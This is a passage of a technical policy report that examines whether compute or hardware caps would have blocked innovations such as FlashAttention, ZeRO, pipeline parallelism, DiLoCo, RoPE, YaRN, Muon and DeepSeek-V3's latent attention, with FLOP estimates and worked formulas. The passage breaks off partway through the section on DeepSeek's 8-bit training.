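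Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon and Dao at Princeton introduced Mamba in December 2023 as an alternative to attention. Like a recurrent network, it summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. It also learns which tokens to keep in the state and which to ignore. Gu and Dao borrowed from FlashAttention by keeping the state in the GPU's small memory and recalculating it in the backward pass. Because Mamba changes the model itself, they had to train models to test it. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula. It matched transformers of twice its size on several tests. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia used far more compute to validate the design, training models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7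 × 10^23 FLOP for a single run. They found that pure Mamba models were worse than transformers at copying details from their input, but that a mixture of Mamba and attention layers beat an ordinary transformer. Developers have mostly adopted such mixtures, as AI21 did in Jamba, Nvidia in Nemotron-H and IBM in Granite 4.0.

### What the university groups depended on

All these groups used Nvidia chips and Nvidia's programming tools. American government agencies and companies including Google and Facebook supported Stanford's work on FlashAttention. The companies depended on the research too, since it gave them faster software for their own products. But each new generation of chips requires another round of specialised work. Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their program might not transfer between GPU designs, and utilisation did fall to 35% on the H100.

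A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would have allowed the FlashAttention, PagedAttention and LLM.int8() experiments. It would also allow two B200s, which are enough to write and time an attention program for the newest chips. Having access to those chips and engineers who understand them would matter more than the number of chips.

Some of the groups also depended on large models that others had trained. The Berkeley and Washington researchers worked with Meta's OPT and Llama models, which a university could not have come close to affording to train. Training a model of 6.7 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If each project had been capped at 10^21 FLOP, Dettmers and colleagues would have had no well-trained models large enough to show how serious the outlier problem becomes, and much less reason to solve it. FlashAttention's benefits, by contrast, were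 already clear on GPT-2 small, which its inventors could train themselves in under three days.

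## Training one model across thousands of chips

FlashAttention uses each chip more efficiently, but a large model needs more memory than one chip has and would take too long to train on it. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 on a single V100 would have taken about 288 years. Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, mostly with methods from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Testing these methods takes many chips, but often only a few training steps, because most of them, like FlashAttention, leave the mathematics unchanged.

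### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After each step, the chips average their gradients, which measure how a change in each parameter would alter the loss. All copies then make the same adjustment, so they stay identical. This works only if the whole model fits on one chip. On a V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory, the limit was about 1.4 billion parameters.

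Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, showed at Nvidia how to do this in a transformer with little communication. The small conventional network in each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f to every number, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. If two GPUs share the work, the first takes half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows, and the second takes the rest:

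f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU calculates one term independently, and the GPUs exchange data only to add the two terms together. For attention, each GPU computes some of the heads. A layer needs two such exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism depends on fast links because every layer needs these exchanges. In a Microsoft cluster from 2019, the links carried 300 gigabytes a second inside a server but only 12.5 between servers. When Microsoft researchers used tensor parallelism to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each V100 ran at about 5 TFLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak.

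Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. The chips pass on only the output of the last layer in each group, so slower links are enough. But if the whole batch goes through at once, only one chip works at a time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced this waste at Google by cutting the batch into micro-batches, so that the first chip can start on the second micro-batch while the second chip handles the first. Some chips still wait at the beginning and end of each step. With p chips and m micro-batches, this idle time, known as the bubble, is

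bubble = (p − 1) / m

as a fraction of the useful time. For four chips it is 3/8 with 8 micro-batches and 3/32 with 32. Using 32 micro-batches, Huang and colleagues made a transformer train 3.5 times as fast on eight of Google's chips as on two. On Nvidia P100s without fast links, the speed-up was still 3.3.

### How ZeRO shares out the memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In a common set-up, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, and its state is a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 gigabytes, although its parameters take up only 15.

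Ordinary data parallelism stores all 120 gigabytes on every chip. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), developed at Microsoft, removes this duplication in three stages. Each stage divides one more kind of data among the N chips. The table shows the memory per GPU for the 7.5-billion-parameter model with 64 GPUs, as in the paper's example, and with five, calculated by the same formulas.

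| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | 64 GPUs | 5 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 120 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 48 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 36 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 24 GB |

These figures leave out activations, the outputs of each layer that the program keeps for the backward pass. Developers can save most of that memory by recalculating activations when they need them, but this takes about a third more computation.

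The first two stages add no communication. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips average the gradients by adding up each slice on one chip and then sending the sums to all the others. With ZeRO, the chip that adds up a slice also updates the matching parameters and sends out the new parameters instead of the sums. In the third stage, the chips must collect each layer's parameters before using them, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, which raises total communication by half.

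Meta built the third stage into PyTorch as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes how each GPU gathers a layer's parameters, does the calculation and immediately discards the parts that belong to other GPUs. Universities also use FSDP. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, used it to train Portuguese language models on a cluster at the University of Bonn.

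### The hardware behind each method

Narayanan and colleagues, from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, combined all three kinds of parallelism in a method they called PTD-P. For a model with a trillion parameters, they used tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs in each server and a pipeline across 64 servers, and ran six copies of this setup. The 3,072 A100s ran at 52% of their peak speed. They also shortened the bubble by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one. With v groups per GPU, the bubble shrinks by a factor of v, but communication grows by the same factor.

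Barnett gives these estimates for the main methods:

| Method | Inventors | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) | Development compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | Google | 16,189 | 1.85 × 10^21 |
| Megatron tensor parallelism | Nvidia | 64,000 | 6.98 × 10^22 |
| ZeRO | Microsoft | 50,000 | negligible |
| PTD-P | Nvidia, Stanford, Microsoft | 479,232 | negligible |
| FSDP | Meta | 79,872 | negligible |
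| RingAttention | University of California, Berkeley | 400,000 | 9.65 × 10^20 |
| Zero-bubble pipelines | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | 4,992 | negligible |

Google and Nvidia used more operations because they also trained large models to completion. Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula. Timing the method took much less compute. One training step of that model needs about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, so a hundred steps would use less than a tenth of what the transformer experiments took.

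However, "negligible" is misleading for PTD-P. By the paper's formula, one step of the trillion-parameter model took 5 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than Barnett's total for the transformer. Twenty steps would take a little over half an hour on the 3,072 GPUs and use up a small budget. That much compute is negligible only compared with a full training run, which would have taken about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

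The hardware figures are also approximate. Barnett's number for PTD-P equals the peak speed of 1,536 A100s, half as many as the largest run used. Barnett's number for the zero-bubble work equals the peak speed of 16 A100s, but the paper reports tests on up to 32.

### Two exceptions

RingAttention, which came from a university, divides a long text among chips arranged in a ring (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023, *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*). Each chip keeps the queries for its own part of the text while blocks of keys and values travel from chip to chip. The running softmax that FlashAttention uses lets the blocks arrive in any order. If a chip performs F operations a second and its link carries B bytes a second, the transfer adds no time as long as each block contains at least F/B tokens. For A100s, this minimum is about 1,000 tokens over the fast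 links inside a server and 25,000 over the slower links between servers.

The Berkeley group had so much hardware because Google gave it access to TPUs through a research programme. Its largest system could run at most 280,000 TFLOP/s at the chips' stated peak speed, which is less than Barnett's figure but far more than most universities own. On that system, a model of 7 billion parameters could train on texts of 8.2 million tokens, compared with 16,000 for the best earlier method. To test how well a model could use long texts, the group adapted a Llama model on 32 rented A100s and stopped at 512,000 tokens because of its budget. Matei Zaharia had also worked on PTD-P while at Stanford, so some of the group's experience with large clusters came from him.

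Sea AI Lab improved pipelines with much less hardware. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, noticed that the backward pass does two jobs. One calculates the signal that the previous group of layers needs, and the other calculates the gradients of the chip's own parameters. Nothing else in the pipeline depends on the second job, so a chip can do it when it would otherwise be idle. If the forward pass and the two backward jobs each take one unit of time, the idle time falls from 3(p − 1) units to p − 1 with no extra memory, and to zero with about twice as much memory for activations.

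The version that used more memory trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model 23% faster than the standard schedule on eight A100s, and a 28.3-billion-parameter model 30% faster on 32. To check that it was correct, the group compared the losses from the two schedules after every step and found them identical to the last bit.

### Whether simulation or a small cluster would have been enough

Calculation alone can predict much of how these methods behave. The bubble formula needs no experiment, and Qi and colleagues found their schedules by timing each part of a step and giving the timings to a search program. When Rajbhandari and colleagues published ZeRO, they had tested its first two stages and only analysed the third. Their memory formula predicted that 64 V100s could train a model of 7.6 billion parameters with the first stage, and the largest one that ran had 6.2 billion. *Memory and Bandwidth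 are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (2025), a later study of FSDP's efficiency, simulated all models above 175 billion parameters because real tests would have taken too much compute.

Researchers can get most of the remaining evidence from small clusters. GPipe's test without fast links needed eight P100s, the same number as the transformer experiments. RingAttention already let models handle texts eight times longer on eight A100s, and the gain grew in proportion to the number of chips. Two servers, with 32 V100s in total, were enough to show that tensor parallelism fails between servers. All of these tests would fit under a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s.

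Communication at very large scale is harder to predict. Narayanan and colleagues compared PTD-P with ZeRO's third stage on a model the size of GPT-3, at a constant batch size.

| GPUs | ZeRO, speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | ZeRO, days to train | PTD-P, speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | PTD-P, days to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

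PTD-P and ZeRO are almost equally fast on 384 GPUs. With ZeRO, going from 768 to 1,536 GPUs saves no time, because each GPU has half as much to calculate but must still receive all the parameters. An engineer could have predicted that ZeRO would eventually slow down, but the number of GPUs at which this happens depends on the network and the software. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeRO, since developers can combine it with tensor parallelism. Even so, a group with a few dozen GPUs could have invented PTD-P without learning how much it helps.

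### What would still be useful with few chips

A cap that prevented such large tests would also remove most of the need for them, because a laboratory limited to five H100s would have little use for a pipeline across 64 servers. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch system for training language models, says FSDP alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs.

ZeRO would be useful to a developer with five H100s. Together the chips have 400 gigabytes of memory, enough for the parameters, gradients and optimizer state of a model with up to 25 billion parameters, minus whatever the activations take up. Without ZeRO or another way of splitting the model, the limit would be 5 billion. Training the 25-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about a year and a half at 30% utilisation, so the developer could make use of the extra memory. The software is already public,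 so a new cap on compute would not take it away.

### DiLoCo and scattered hardware

The methods above assume all the chips are in one place with fast links between them. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a method from Google DeepMind, instead trains on separate groups of chips with poor connections between them. Each group starts from the same parameters and trains its own copy for many steps. The groups then average their changes, apply the average to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again. With eight groups, the model did as well as one trained in the usual way and needed 500 times less communication.

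Unlike ZeRO or a pipeline, DiLoCo changes the ordinary training calculation, so researchers have to train models to find out whether it works. They can do this at small scale. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) used software designed to train a simple chatbot for about $100. The company Prime Intellect ran larger tests. In 2024 it released an open version, OpenDiLoCo, and used the approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on GPUs across three continents. Training on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/350 of the estimate for GPT-4.

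*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lets the groups keep calculating while they exchange data, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo. By September 2026, researchers were also using infrequent averaging inside a single supercomputer. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) combined it with FSDP on 512 A100s, averaging every eight steps while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That run covered only about 150 million tokens, too few to show how good a fully trained model would be.

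DiLoCo could weaken a hardware cap that applies to each owner separately. Eight groups with five H100s each could together perform about 4 × 10^23 operations a year at 30% utilisation, more than it took to train GPT-3. Each group must be able to train a complete copy of the model, so the memory of its five chips would still limit the model to at most 25 billion parameters. Barnett warns that progress in this kind of training could seriously challenge limits on large training runs. To stop groups from avoiding the cap by pooling their chips, a regulator would have to count all the hardware used in a run, whoever owns it.

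## Contributions from open communities and small companies

Some innovations in today's leading models came from people with about eight GPUs or fewer. A small company in Shenzhen developed the usual way of representing word order, hobbyists posting under pseudonyms found how to make trained models accept longer texts, and participants in a public speed contest developed an optimizer that companies now use for models with a trillion parameters. Groups with more compute later ran the large tests.

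### Rotary position embeddings

The original transformer marked word order by adding a pattern of numbers to each token's vector. But in language, the distance between two words is usually what matters. In early 2021, Jianlin Su of Zhuiyi Technology described a way to build that distance directly into attention, first in Chinese blog posts and then, with his coworkers, in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They called the method rotary position embedding, or RoPE.

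A query or key made of two numbers is an arrow on a flat surface. RoPE turns the arrow by a fixed angle θ for every position in the text, so a token at position m gets a turn of m × θ. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Turning does not change the lengths, so for a query at position m and a key at position n,

score = |q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before turning. Only the distance m − n affects the score.

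Suppose θ is 30 degrees and both arrows start as (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3, the arrows have turned by 150 and 90 degrees. They are 60 degrees apart, which gives a score of 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 they are still 60 degrees apart. For neighbouring tokens the angle is 30 degrees and the score is 0.87.

Real queries are longer. A Llama model's have 128 numbers, which RoPE treats as 64 pairs that turn at different speeds:

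θ_d = 10,000^(−2d/128), for d = 0 to 63

The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of a text.

Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments took 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP on hardware capable of 1,000 TFLOP/s, equal to eight V100s. Five H100s could do the same work in about 18 hours.

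### How EleutherAI tested and spread it

Outside China, few researchers had noticed Su's posts. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that had formed on the chat service Discord in 2020, explained the method in English and tested it against two established ones. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) gives the loss at the end of six training runs:

| Position method | 125 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 1.4 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens |
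|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Relative positions, as in Google's T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| RoPE | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The larger model learned about 30% faster with RoPE than with learned positions, and 10 to 20% faster than with T5's method. RoPE slowed each training step by 1 to 3%, so the compute-equivalent gain was modest, at most about 1.3. RoPE also works with methods that speed up attention by never building the full table of scores, whereas T5's method does not because it adds a number to every entry in that table.

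By the usual formula, the six runs took about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly three times Barnett's estimate for the original experiments. The volunteers thought such checks were necessary because few of the many proposed improvements to the transformer had worked in other people's code. They added RoPE to four public software libraries. In 2021 they also used it in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, trained with about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP on chips that Google lent through its research programme.

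Google used RoPE in PaLM, Meta in Llama, and DeepSeek in DeepSeek-V3. Meta's first Llama paper credits Su for the method and names GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's model family, as the inspiration for using it. RoPE has since spread to image and 3D models. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) speeds up its computation on Huawei's chips.

### Longer texts through forum posts

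A model that uses RoPE does badly on texts longer than those it was trained on. The first Llama models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, too short for 23 of RoPE's 64 rotating pairs of dimensions to complete a full turn. In a longer text, those pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev posted a simple remedy, position interpolation, which researchers at Meta published at about the same time. It divides every position by a factor s. If s is 4, the token at position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000, which was covered in training. But neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter as far apart in angle, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish.

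Another hobbyist, bloc97, proposed slowing the pairs by different amounts. Replacing the base of 10,000 with

b′ = 10,000 × s^(128/126)

leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the slowest by the full factor s. For s = 4, the new base is about 40,900. According to bloc97, the formula took a lunch break to derive and the code change was three lines long. Llama could then read 4,096 tokens with little loss of quality and no further training, which was fortunate, because bloc97 had no means of training a large model. Developers of a Chinese version of Llama had just added position interpolation to their software. As airaria (2023) reports in *Extend context size without fine-tuning*, they found bloc97's method better up to at least 6,000 tokens and switched to it by 5 July.

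The new method had a weakness. It pushed some pairs slightly beyond the angles they had reached in training, so after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on long texts it did worse than position interpolation. The corrected version compares each pair's wavelength λ, the number of tokens it needs for a full turn, with the original training length L:

- If L/λ is above 32, the speed stays the same. In the first Llama models, this applies to 17 pairs.
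- If L/λ is below 1, the pair slows by the full factor s. This applies to 23 pairs.
- The other 24 pairs get a mixture, and the fastest of them change least.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, combined this correction with a small change to attention. They divided the scores by a number t, chosen so that

√(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1

For s = 16, this multiplies every score by 1.63, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Bowen Peng (bloc97) was by then working with Nous Research, a small American company, and his coauthors included members of EleutherAI.

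Their comparison of fine-tuning times covers models with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Developer | New length (tokens) | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | Nous Research and others | 32,000 | 128 |
| YaRN | Nous Research and others | 64,000 | 256 |
| YaRN | Nous Research and others | 128,000 | 384 |
| Position interpolation | Meta | 16,000 | 640 |
| Larger base, Code Llama | Meta | about 100,000 | 6,400 |
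| Larger base, long-context Llama 2 | Meta | about 50,000 | 64,000 |

The last two rows exaggerate YaRN's advantage, because Meta trained those models on far more text to make them better overall. Still, 384 GPU-hours is two days on eight GPUs, and costs less than $800 at $2 per GPU-hour. At 30% utilisation, it comes to 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta used about 650 times as much compute to train the Llama 2 model that Peng and colleagues started from.

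YaRN did reduce the models' quality somewhat. On the MMLU exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 43.8 to 41.7 after its context was extended to 128,000 tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.8 to 51.9. Princeton researchers reported in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) that models extended with so little training, by YaRN among other methods, could not even reliably find one sentence hidden in a long text. The researchers instead trained Llama 3 on another 40 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as in YaRN's longest run.

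Companies adopted the community's methods quickly anyway. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used a version that adjusts s to the length of the current text, which Jeffrey Quesnelle had posted on Reddit under the name emozilla. Code Llama raised the base to 1 million. Peng and colleagues class this as bloc97's method, though Meta's researchers may have arrived at it independently. Meta also tested a larger base in experiments that Barnett estimates took 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP, then used a larger base in Llama 3. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss extended their context with YaRN. YaRN is not among Barnett's 36 innovations, so his catalogue may undercount low-compute work of this kind.

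### The Muon optimizer

Andrej Karpathy had written a program that trained a copy of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, on a server with eight H100s. In 2024, Keller Jordan started a contest to reach the same loss on the same kind of server in less time. Anyone could submit code, and the entries and their training logs were public.

Karpathy's program took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record was 24.9 minutes in October, about 5 minutes in November and under 3 minutes in 2025. One of the first improvements was adding RoPE. The original run took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP on hardware that would cost $12 to rent, so a contestant could try a hundred ideas at full length for about $1,200.

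The October record introduced Muon, a new optimizer. The standard choice was AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter had developed at the University of Freiburg with about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change from that parameter's own recent gradients. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once:

1. It keeps a running sum of recent gradients, called the momentum, in a matrix M.
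2. It orthogonalises M, as explained below.
3. It changes the parameters by the result, multiplied by the learning rate.

Like any matrix, the momentum M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe sets of perpendicular directions and Σ holds the strength of M in each. A few directions usually dominate, so an ordinary update changes the model mostly along those. Orthogonalising replaces M with UVᵀ, which has a strength of 1 in every direction, so the weaker directions also affect training.

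Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow. Muon scales M down to a matrix X whose strengths are at most 1, and then repeats this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

If M has strengths of 3 and 0.3, scaling reduces them to 0.995 and 0.0995, and five rounds then bring them to 0.70 and 0.71. They only need to be nearly equal, so it doesn't matter that they fall short of 1. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, so it runs fast on GPUs. Muon also stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two. Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network, and AdamW usually updates the other parameters, such as the embeddings.

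*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record for training a small image classifier on one A100 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. Jordan and colleagues used Muon to match GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, for $175 of compute.

### Moonshot's test at scale

None of this showed that Muon would work in a large model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested that in 2025. Jianlin Su, who had joined the company by then, worked on the project. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the two changes Moonshot made to Muon. One was adding weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that pulls parameters slightly towards zero at each step.

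Moonshot's other change was to adjust the size of the updates. In an orthogonalised matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry has a size of 1/√max(A, B), so each parameter changes less in a larger matrix. Moonshot multiplied the update by 0.2 × √max(A, B). For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, this raises the typical entry from 1/64 to 0.2, about the size of an AdamW update. Developers can then keep the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW.

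Moonshot experimented on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model and code. The training took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, some 14,000 times as much as Karpathy's run.

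Using Muon on larger models brought new problems. *Dion* (2025) considers a training run like that of Meta's Llama 3 405B, where Muon in theory adds 0.5% to the computation. But Moonshot's software had many GPUs repeat the same orthogonalisation, which could have made the optimizer the bottleneck. Moonshot also found that attention scores could grow out of control in large models, more often with Muon than with AdamW, a problem that no contestant with eight GPUs could have found and fixed. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, Moonshot therefore added a rule that shrinks the query and key matrices whenever a score gets too high. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, without a sudden jump in loss.

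Z.ai also used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model in 2025. PyTorch now includes it as a standard optimizer, with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use Muon in their best models.

### How much Muon really saves

Inventors often tune a new optimizer more carefully than the old one they compare it with. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared ten optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each one separately. Raising the learning rate alone in a common AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many new optimizers had claimed. The best alternatives, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

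Moonshot's models were of similar size, so scale alone cannot explain why its estimate was 2. Tuning probably accounts for some of the difference, and batch size may matter too. Essential AI, co-founded by Ashish Vaswani of the transformer paper, found that Muon worked especially well with large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) confirms this at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not.

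The 2026 result makes it unlikely that Muon's advantage vanishes in large models, although the Stanford trend might suggest that it does. But large batches mainly help developers who want to spread each training step over more chips. A laboratory with five H100s should expect a gain closer to 1.1x than to 2x when training a billion-parameter model. It should expect even less if it only fine-tunes other people's models, since *MuonAll* notes that Moonshot found Muon no better than AdamW for fine-tuning a public model.

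### What a cap would have changed

The first demonstrations took far less compute than the tests that followed.

| Innovation | First demonstration | Compute (FLOP) | Large test | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Zhuiyi Technology | 9.6 × 10^19 | EleutherAI's GPT-J | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Larger RoPE base | bloc97 | no training | Meta's experiments | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Muon | Jordan's contest | under 10^19 per run | Moonshot's Moonlight | 1.0 × 10^23 |

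These examples are all successes, and nobody has counted the forum posts and contest entries that produced nothing useful. The inventors also could not have paid for the large tests that show which ideas fail at scale.

A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed all three demonstrations but none of the three large tests. A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would have limited contestants to five H100s instead of eight and lengthened Karpathy's run from 45 minutes to 72. A cap on everyone would also remove much of the need for the large tests, as it would for training across thousands of chips. A compute-optimal model of 1.2 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, so a small laboratory could still compare optimizers at close to the largest size allowed.

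Open models would be harder to replace. RoPE and Muon needed only public code and data, but bloc97, like the Berkeley and Washington groups, relied on a model that Meta had trained. People could still experiment with existing open models, but nobody could train another model like Llama 2 7B under a cap of 10^21 FLOP.

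## DeepSeek's savings under chip restrictions

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored slightly higher on standard tests than Meta's largest Llama model and took about an eleventh as much chip time to train. American export rules had limited which chips the company could buy. DeepSeek is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether a scarcity of chips leads to efficiency, although it had far more hardware than the volunteers and small companies behind RoPE, YaRN and Muon.

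### What DeepSeek had and what it could not buy

In October 2022, the United States stopped exports to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which does the calculations used in AI training as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. In October 2023, the United States stopped exports of the H800 to China too.

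DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It had designed a network for up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. The company began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that already had a stock of Nvidia processors, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. That stock included a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek has not published a full count of its chips, but the 2,048 H800s alone could deliver about 2 million TFLOP/s, 400 times a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek was short of compute only compared with companies that had tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

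Some of V3's design follows directly from the slow links. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it needs constant exchanges between chips. In the mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 experts spread over eight servers, but DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server it visits, so the limit halves the worst-case traffic. Even so, up to 20 of the 132 processors on each H800 had to handle communication instead of calculation.

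### Multi-head latent attention

A language model stores keys and values for earlier tokens in a cache, which can take more memory than the model itself when the text is long. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed that all attention heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention, a later compromise from Google, lets each group of heads share a set.

DeepSeek introduced a different method, multi-head latent attention, in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. In V3, it works as follows:

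1. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector of about 7,000 numbers by a learned matrix, which gives a latent vector c of 512 numbers. The cache stores c instead of the keys and values.
2. Each head has its own learned matrices that turn c back into a key and a value.
3. The program never has to rebuild the keys. If a head's key is Wc, its score with a query q is

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

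The program multiplies the query by Wᵀ once and compares the result with every stored c. A similar rearrangement avoids rebuilding the values.

Rotary position embeddings interfere with this, because they insert a rotation between q and W that differs for every distance between tokens. DeepSeek therefore gave each token a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, to encode its position. As *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) explains, each head adds the position score and the content score. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

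At 2 bytes per number, that is 1,152 bytes. Standard attention with V3's 128 heads would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each head, or 2 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 bytes. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same two figures, which differ by a factor of 57. The table extends them to V3's 61 layers and adds grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values, as in Llama 3.

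| Attention in a model of V3's shape | Bytes per token per layer | Per token, all layers | Text of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65,536 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, eight sets | 4,096 | 0.25 MB | 32 GB |
| Latent | 1,152 | 0.07 MB | 9 GB |

With standard attention, the cache for a single text of this length would not fit on five H100s. But most developers had moved to grouped-query attention by 2024, and DeepSeek's cache is 3.6 times smaller than that method would need. Zhao and colleagues report a cache seven times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B's, but about half of that advantage comes from Llama having twice as many layers.

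Barnett estimates that developing latent attention took 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take five H100s more than three years. Nearly all of it went into showing that the smaller cache did not make the model worse. The estimate matches the compute for four training runs. DeepSeek trained a model of about 16 billion parameters and one of about 250 billion, each once with standard attention and once with latent attention, and latent attention scored slightly higher on most tests. The smaller pair alone took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, still far above a small compute budget.

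### 8-bit training and multi-token prediction

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory, and H100s and H800s multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But as with LLM.int8(), when a group of numbers shares a scale, one unusually large number makes the others imprecise. DeepSeek therefore used small groups, with a separate scale for every 128 activations and every block of 128 by 128 parameters. The chip also drops digits when it adds up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved partial sums to more precise arithmetic.

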